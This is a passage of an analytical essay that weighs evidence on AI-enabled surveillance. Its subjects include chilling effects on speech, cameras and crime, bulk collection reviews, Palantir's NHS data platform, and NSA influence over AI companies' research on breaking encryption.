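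Interviews can reveal reasons for people's behaviour that averages don't show. A Brooklyn imam, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said people told him they would pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque. Accounts like his and Alim's from Xinjiang describe how surveillance changes individual lives, but they can't be used to estimate how many people are affected. Interviews also probably leave out the most frightened people, who are unlikely to agree to take part.

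### What researchers have shown about AI

These experiments measured how people respond to believing they are watched, and none of them tested AI. People who already believe they are watched may not care whether a clerk or a language model does the monitoring. AI could still matter if people think it makes their posts much more likely to be read.

In a New York lawsuit, three American trade unions allege that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI to search the posts of foreigners living legally in the United States for views the government dislikes, and then threaten their immigration status. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes union members deleting accounts, skipping protests and giving up leadership roles. According to EFF, more than 60% of the car workers' union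 members who responded to a survey cited in the case said they had changed their social media activity because of the monitoring.

The administration says it can revoke the visas of foreigners who advocate change by force and violence, according to LegalReader. Lisa Femia, an EFF lawyer, replied that the list of unwelcome views keeps growing unpredictably, which makes the chilling effect worse. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in October. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't establish the facts.

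The survey is weak evidence about AI in particular. It comes from one side of a lawsuit, and members who had changed their behaviour may have been more likely to respond. Officials had also publicly threatened people with deportation and detained some of them, which would frighten people even if officials read every post without AI.

The clearest attempt to separate the effects of AI from those of older surveillance comes from China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away. More cameras made no reliable difference across a whole city. But cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where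 cameras were dense, which fits the earlier finding that police purchases of facial recognition software dampened unrest.

The paper's explanation is that people are careful where they can see a camera, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. If so, AI increases the power to stop people more than it increases their fear of being watched. However, the city-level result is only a correlation, and a government that buys facial recognition may also be repressive in other ways. Evidence from democracies is even more limited. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, which is critical of these tools, concedes that there may not yet be extensive evidence of their impact on protesters.

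### Cameras, facial recognition and crime

There is good evidence that ordinary cameras reduce crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. A simple comparison could make cameras look useless or even harmful, because cities with more crime may install more of them. To avoid this bias, they used differences in camera numbers linked to having a local camera manufacturer, since cities with one tended to install more. Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373, which they consider highly cost-effective.

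Their method assumes that a local camera industry affects crime only through the cameras, but the industry might also make a city richer, which could itself reduce crime. Studies elsewhere also find that cameras reduce crime, however. In Medellín, Colombia, where cameras were placed almost at random, Gomez, Mejia and Tobon (2021), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, found that both crimes and arrests fell. The city had not increased its capacity to monitor the cameras, so they probably deterred offenders rather than helping the police catch them.

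Cameras can also move crime elsewhere. In Ecuador they cut crime by about 12% overall, or 5,800 reported crimes a year, but *Crime and Video Surveillance* found that some crime moved to blocks without cameras. Estimates for the watched area alone therefore overstate the benefit to the whole city. In *cameras are good*, a crime economist cites reductions of 20% to 25% in areas with cameras, which may overstate the citywide benefit for the same reason.

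Higher spending on cameras made residents of Chinese cities feel safer, according to *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* explains that migrants felt safer only if they also had strong social ties.

The figures for police facial recognition mostly count scans, identifications and arrests. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* cites a police report that the technology identified 3,000 missing children in New Delhi in four days. South Wales Police scanned over 50,000 faces in 2019 and identified nine people for arrest. London's facial recognition cameras led to 962 arrests in a year. Finding missing children is a real benefit, but these totals don't show how many of the people police would have found anyway, or whether crime fell. Cameras themselves have been shown to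 reduce crime, but that reduction can't simply be credited to the AI that now analyses their footage.

### Bulk collection and terrorism

Official reviews disagree about bulk collection, partly because they examined different programmes. In 2014 the US privacy oversight board reviewed the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden had revealed. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The board did find foreign collection under Section 702 valuable.

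David Anderson's 2016 review of Britain's bulk powers was much more favourable. He concluded that bulk interception, which is aimed mainly at communications abroad, was vital to the intelligence agencies, and that the alternatives were often slower, riskier or less effective. The findings are compatible because investigators can get a suspect's phone records at home with an ordinary legal order, but they can't send one to a militia in another country.

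Both reviews relied on secret cases, many supplied by the agencies. Agencies have good reason to offer their best examples, so the American board's failure to find a good one is stronger evidence than Anderson's success. Neither the board nor Anderson could estimate how many attacks would have happened without the programmes. The reviews also provide no evidence about the value of using language models on the same data.

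### Comparing crimes with silence

Police can count burglaries before and after installing cameras, but there is no way to count the articles that journalists decided not to write or the meetings that organisers never called. Penney could measure a loss only because Wikipedia records its traffic and the news broke on a known date.

Suppose a monitoring system in a city of a million adults prevents 1,000 crimes a year, at a cost of about $6.4 million, but makes 3% of adults, or 30,000 people, keep quiet about politics. There is no agreed way to put a monetary value on their silence, and the harm depends heavily on who they are. The city loses little if most of them would only have grumbled to a neighbour, but it may lose more than it gains if they include the few people who would have exposed a corrupt mayor.

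Surveillance can also distort the evidence of its own benefits. Ma and colleagues found that people in cities with more cameras reported being more satisfied with the government. They may well have been more satisfied, because their streets were safer. But Karpa's results suggest that some people answer political questions more carefully when they think of surveillance, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether people are satisfied or just being cautious.

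American courts have usually wanted firmer evidence of harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's monitoring of Vietnam War protesters, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" did not give people the right to sue, as *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* explains. In 2013 the Court applied similar reasoning to foreign-intelligence surveillance. The rule blocks speculative claims, but it requires people to prove the effects of programmes whose details only the government knows.

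### "Nothing to hide"

Many people argue that surveillance does not harm those who have done nothing wrong, and for an ordinary street camera this is often close to the truth. A shopkeeper gains if there are fewer robberies outside, and the camera may change nothing else about her day. The experiments also suggest that most people behave much as before when they are reminded of surveillance.

But the people who stopped reading about terrorism on Wikipedia had done nothing wrong either. A defender of surveillance could call their fear mistaken, because Penney found no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading such articles. Better information might reduce that fear, but people would have to believe it, and Karpa's promise of encryption made no difference.

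The reply also holds only if the people watching share one's idea of what is wrong. Police in Xinjiang looked for residents who seldom used their front door. A foreign student in the United States may post something lawful today and learn next year that officials count it as hostile. Even someone whose conduct never attracts suspicion can be harmed by a false match.

Monitoring can also affect people who have nothing to hide, because they depend on what others are willing to say. In Kazakhstan, the reminder had the most effect on people who followed foreign news, who were otherwise the most willing to answer political questions. Their neighbours may therefore lose the chance to hear from them.

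## Whether civilian uses of AI are being subordinated to control

A hospital that can't get the AI it needs because security agencies have taken it has lost something, even if nobody ever watches its patients. The subordination claim is about losses of this kind. It can mean at least three things, and each would leave different evidence:

1. Civilian work loses money, staff or computing power to security work. A school or hospital project that closed because a security agency took its funds or its engineers would confirm this. Steady growth in both kinds of work would count against it.
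2. Companies redesign civilian products to serve monitoring. The sign would be a feature, or a right of access, that police or spies need and the product's ordinary users don't. A product that keeps its purpose and lets no security agency in would count against it.
3. Security agencies gain authority over civilian research or supply. They would have to be able to stop work or sales that benefit civilians, and to do so for the sake of control. Advice that companies can safely ignore wouldn't be enough, and nor would a rule that protects the public.

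### Money, staff and computing power

The leading AI companies earn most of their revenue from civilian customers. The Pentagon's 2025 contract made up at most 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue. If customers use computing power roughly in proportion to what they pay, the Pentagon uses no more than 0.5% of OpenAI's computing power. The Pentagon has about three million staff, so even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would make up well under 1% of its hundreds of millions of users.

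*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments are taking charge of advanced AI, but its own figures show that little of the money has come from them. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. In February 2026, the month its dispute with the Pentagon peaked, Anthropic raised another $30 billion, 150 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

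Grogan warns that some of this money circulates between the same companies. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services, and Amazon counts that spending as revenue. Investment is therefore a poor measure of how much civilians want AI, but it is still good evidence that the money isn't coming from the armed forces.

Hospitals and schools may still not get the AI they need. Other commercial customers can also outbid a hospital, and given these proportions, a bank or an advertiser is much more likely to outbid it than an army is.

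Privacy International also describes governments raising military spending while cutting social programmes, which could deprive civilian AI of funding even if no company changed its plans. It doesn't name a civilian AI project that lost funding this way. Such a project would be hard to find in Britain, because the government can't publish what its departments spend on digital projects each year. Its financial systems don't allow it, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

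The causes of staff shortages are easier to trace. Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analysis for the National Health Service (NHS) in Greater Manchester, told MPs in June 2026 that the NHS had lost digital specialists it needed when they took voluntary redundancy during a reorganisation. Another witness, Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added that the NHS has long struggled to compete with private employers, and neither witness blamed security agencies.

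In China, firms released more commercial software after they won police contracts. The claim that security work crowds out civilian work therefore looks false for the big commercial companies, but nobody has properly tested it for public budgets.

### A health service on a defence contractor's software

Palantir's work for the NHS is an obvious test of whether companies redesign civilian products to serve monitoring. In November 2023, NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years.

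To book an operation, a hospital may have to look up the patient in one system, the operating theatres in another and the free beds in a third. The platform connects to these systems and shows their data in one place. Palantir does similar data fusion for intelligence analysts, but the stated purpose here is to shorten waiting lists and get patients home sooner.

*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the main controls. Each participating hospital trust has a separate version of the platform, and NHS England runs a national one. Local bodies remove names and NHS numbers from the data they send to the national version. Each trust is the "data controller" of its own version, meaning it decides what the data is for. Palantir is a "processor" and may handle the data only as the controllers instruct.

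One of these controls has apparently become looser. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, was told that the supplier would see data only with the NHS's approval and under strict supervision. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of the June hearing, Martin Wrigley, a visiting MP, cited a Financial Times report that NHS England had stopped approving access project by project for engineers moving data into the national version, and had given them administrators' rights instead. He also suggested that nobody had consulted the National Data Guardian, the official who advises on the use of health records. The government has since published more detail on which engineers can see the data.

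Broad access for engineers makes leaks or misuse more likely, but it isn't evidence that either has happened. The platform's listed uses, such as operating theatre schedules, bed management and vaccination programmes, don't require anything that only a police force would want. Powell lists the critics' main concerns as the fairness of the procurement, Palantir's values, the difficulty of switching supplier, compatibility with local systems, thin evidence of benefit and public trust. None of these is a case of police, immigration officers or intelligence agencies using the platform, and no such case seems to have come to light.

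Palantir's ELITE app gives people a reason to worry, because it shows American deportation officers addresses from Medicaid. But those addresses came from the federal health department. To do something similar, a British government would need legal grounds and the cooperation of the bodies that control the data. It could then use any supplier's software.

Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, made roughly this argument when she told the committee that what matters is "who controls the data", not who owns the company. She was right that replacing Palantir would remove less of the danger than some campaigners hope. But her argument is less reassuring about the government itself. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that it is "not enough to rely on intent or goodwill", and that engineers should build systems that make later misuse difficult.

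### Whether the platform helps patients

The platform could also fail patients even if no one used it to monitor them, if the NHS had chosen an intelligence contractor's product over one better suited to hospitals. The government's figures suggest it is useful. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, it has helped more than 100,000 additional patients have procedures since March 2024 and reduced discharge delays for long-stay patients by 14%. It has also supported nearly 94,000 cancer patients, of whom 7%, or about 6,600, got a faster diagnosis.

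These figures lack a comparison. Scobie told the committee that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform, since hospitals were improving their systems in other ways too. Hennessy explained that a waiting list can shrink without anyone seeing a doctor sooner, because better data lets a hospital remove people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it.

Results also vary widely between hospitals. Andrew George, an MP on the committee, cited a Financial Times analysis in which performance had worsened at about a third of trusts. Places that relied on spreadsheets and paper seem to gain the most. Greater Manchester had already built its own system, which Hennessy said could match Palantir's for regional planning and includes family doctors' records. So the NHS could probably have had something similar without a defence contractor, though perhaps not everywhere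 or as quickly.

Officials projected benefits of £777 million in 2025, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. In April 2026 a minister spoke of up to £2.4 billion, though the two figures may cover different periods. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform independently, but its final report isn't due until 2029.

Palantir's military work might do harm simply by making patients uneasy. If enough of them refuse to share their records, the data becomes less useful for everyone, even if no security agency ever looks at it. Scobie told MPs that Palantir's military connections make trust more important, and the National Data Guardian asks ministers in *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) to give trust substantial weight when they choose suppliers. Losing patients' trust would be a real drawback of buying from a defence contractor, but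 it would not be subordination to control, because it would serve no security purpose.

On 16 November 2026 the UK government extended Palantir's NHS contract by two years, to March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027. James Frith, the health minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) welcomed the end date on behalf of the campaign group Foxglove but complained that ministers could have ended the deal at once.

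Overall, the NHS platform doesn't support the second version of the claim. A company that built its business serving intelligence agencies sold the platform to a health service. The benefits are uncertain, and the health service would find it hard to leave. But nobody has shown that the company or the government redesigned the platform to watch patients.

### The NSA and AI research on encryption

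Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, and it is one of the few defences against surveillance that doesn't depend on a government's restraint. If a security agency gained control over encryption research, the consequences for civilians would be serious.

Until recently, AI companies did some of this research in the open. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its Mythos model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Governments and companies were already replacing older encryption with "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The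 cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because it might show which of the new methods can be trusted.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration, which was privately becoming alarmed, asked them to pause. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic had held back since October.

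In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They didn't mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they had not just agreed to slow down.

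The NSA plausibly wanted mainly to prevent a disaster. A working attack in the wrong hands could expose banks, hospitals and ordinary people, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. On 2 December the agency publicly urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption, which the two companies say doesn't share the weaknesses. It would have kept quiet if it had only wanted to read other people's messages.

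However, the NSA also breaks codes. Reuters' sources said that it was considering security clearances for researchers, limits on commercial customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and a requirement that the NSA see any significant findings first. An agency that learns of a flaw first can exploit it before anyone fixes it. Moving to new encryption only partly prevents this, because it protects only messages sent after the switch. A new attack could still open older messages that the NSA has already recorded. There is no evidence that the agency has done this, but it would be consistent with urging everybody else to switch.

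Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice signed by the NSA alone described "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two notices needn't conflict, since a weakness can be significant without being immediately usable. Still, outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy is proportionate without knowing which algorithms are affected.

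So far the NSA seems to have more influence than formal authority over this research. Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA's proposals would become binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds, so OpenAI, at least, may not have needed much persuading. But the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes its requests harder to refuse.

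VandeHei alleges more broadly that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he writes that the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, security officials already have considerable power over which AI products civilians receive. But he doesn't name the models or explain the objections, and he approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem.

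The NSA's next steps should make its purpose clearer. If it helps to get the flaws fixed and lets researchers publish once most systems have switched to the new encryption, the pause will have protected civilians. If it keeps the flaws to itself, or extends the restrictions to the new encryption, it will have put surveillance ahead of research that protects people from it. The government overreached in the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. For now, the third version of the claim is partly true, because a security agency has apparently slowed civilian research, though mostly for reasons that look protective.

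### Other explanations for surveillance AI

Security agencies don't account for all the AI used to watch people. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), traces much of it to advertising. In the early 2000s Google found that it could use records of its users' activity to predict which adverts they would click on, and other companies followed. If Zuboff is right, tracking should be heaviest where people shop and browse, and it should continue even if every intelligence agency stopped buying data, neither of which follows from the military explanation.

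The trade in phone locations fits Zuboff's account better, because advertisers paid for the tracking before agencies bought the results. Although Privacy International emphasises the military, it also describes the big technology companies as "expanding from surveillance capitalism" into defence work, which implies that the advertising business came first. Zuboff does give security agencies a secondary role. She argues that after the attacks of September 2001, the US government lost interest in privacy rules that might have restrained companies such as Google.

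If police demand, rather than military demand, drives civilian surveillance, purchases should follow crime and police budgets, and the products should do what detectives need, even where the army buys little AI. Clearview fits this pattern well, since hundreds of police forces had tried its face search before Ukraine's military did.

If authoritarian politics drives surveillance, governments that fear their own people should buy surveillance equipment after protests rather than after wars or increases in the defence budget. Chinese police did buy more face recognition after unrest. The same equipment should also do more harm where courts are weak, which is consistent with the difference between Xinjiang and London. Authoritarian politics does little to explain why London's police wanted the cameras.

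If falling costs explain the growth of surveillance, it should spread to buyers with small budgets and no security mission soon after prices drop. The school in Yanqi that ordered face-recognition terminals for its cafeteria fits this pattern, although politics may also have played a part because the school is in Xinjiang. Cheaper AI also helps hospitals read scans, so under this explanation civilian uses and surveillance should grow together. Subordination would mean that surveillance grows at the expense of civilian uses, and there is little sign of that.

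These explanations can all be true. An advertising company may collect a person's movements, a cheap model may analyze them, and the result of an election may determine whether immigration officers look for that person. The military explanation is still needed for some cases, such as Baltimore's surveillance planes, which no advertiser or shop would have developed, but it explains the other cases poorly.

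### Whether subordination could come later

A critic can accept all this and reply that it is too early to look. In Privacy International's *Challenging the militarisation of tech*, the group warns that "what begins as defence quickly becomes a model of governance". It also argues that governments are coming to depend on technology companies to carry out functions of the state, and elsewhere that military contracts are making those companies "too big to fail". The argument can be filled in like this:

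1. Hospitals, police forces and ministries come to rely on the same few suppliers, who join up their records.
2. The suppliers come to rely on the state for contracts and for permission to operate.
3. Leaving becomes slow and expensive for everyone involved.
4. A later government that wants more control therefore finds the data connected, the supplier willing and the public services unable to walk away.

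The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes the British public sector as already dependent on a few large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. Hennessy told the health committee that the places most at risk of being stuck with Palantir are those that had very little before. Shadbolt added that the supplier will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work, which a competitor would have to learn from scratch. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, the government extended the contract to maintain continuity of care, which is a sensible reason but also a sign of dependence.

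Grogan also worries about concentrated power. He expects commercial and classified AI to separate permanently, with classified systems built on different data, under different rules and with abilities the public can't see. Civilians would then get only what the state didn't want to keep for itself. The secret encryption research could be an early example, since the most capable code-breaking tools may now be unavailable to the civilian experts who would use them to find and repair flaws.

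The leading AI companies would have to change enormously before they depended on security contracts. A company with $20 billion of other sales would need $5 billion a year from security agencies for that work to make up a fifth of its revenue. That is about 50 times the annual value of OpenAI's 2025 contract. The AI companies could become dependent if investors lost patience and ordinary sales collapsed, but they are a long way from that point. Palantir is much closer, with roughly a fifth of its revenue from defence.

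Grogan's separation hasn't gone very far either. The military's chatbots are mostly adapted versions of commercial models, so the technology still tends to reach civilians first. He also argues that a government with its own copy of a model no longer needs the supplier's permission to use it, which is also true of a hospital that downloads an open model.

Dependence on a supplier is a different problem from government control. A hospital that can't leave Palantir may have to pay too much or accept poor service, but this doesn't give the police a right to its records. Somebody in government still has to decide to share them, and laws, courts or press coverage can still block or delay that. Critics argue that joined-up records and a supplier with experience of deportation work would make such a decision much easier to carry out. They are right, and this is a good reason to put strict legal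 limits on the data now, whoever runs the software.

The NHS will find out how dependent it has become when it tries to replace the contract. Frith expects the process to take 18 months and hasn't said whether Palantir may bid. If another supplier can take over in 2029 without disrupting care, the third step of the critic's argument will have failed in one of the cases where it looked strongest. If no other supplier can do the job, the NHS will be locked in, but opening patients' records to the police would still take a separate decision.
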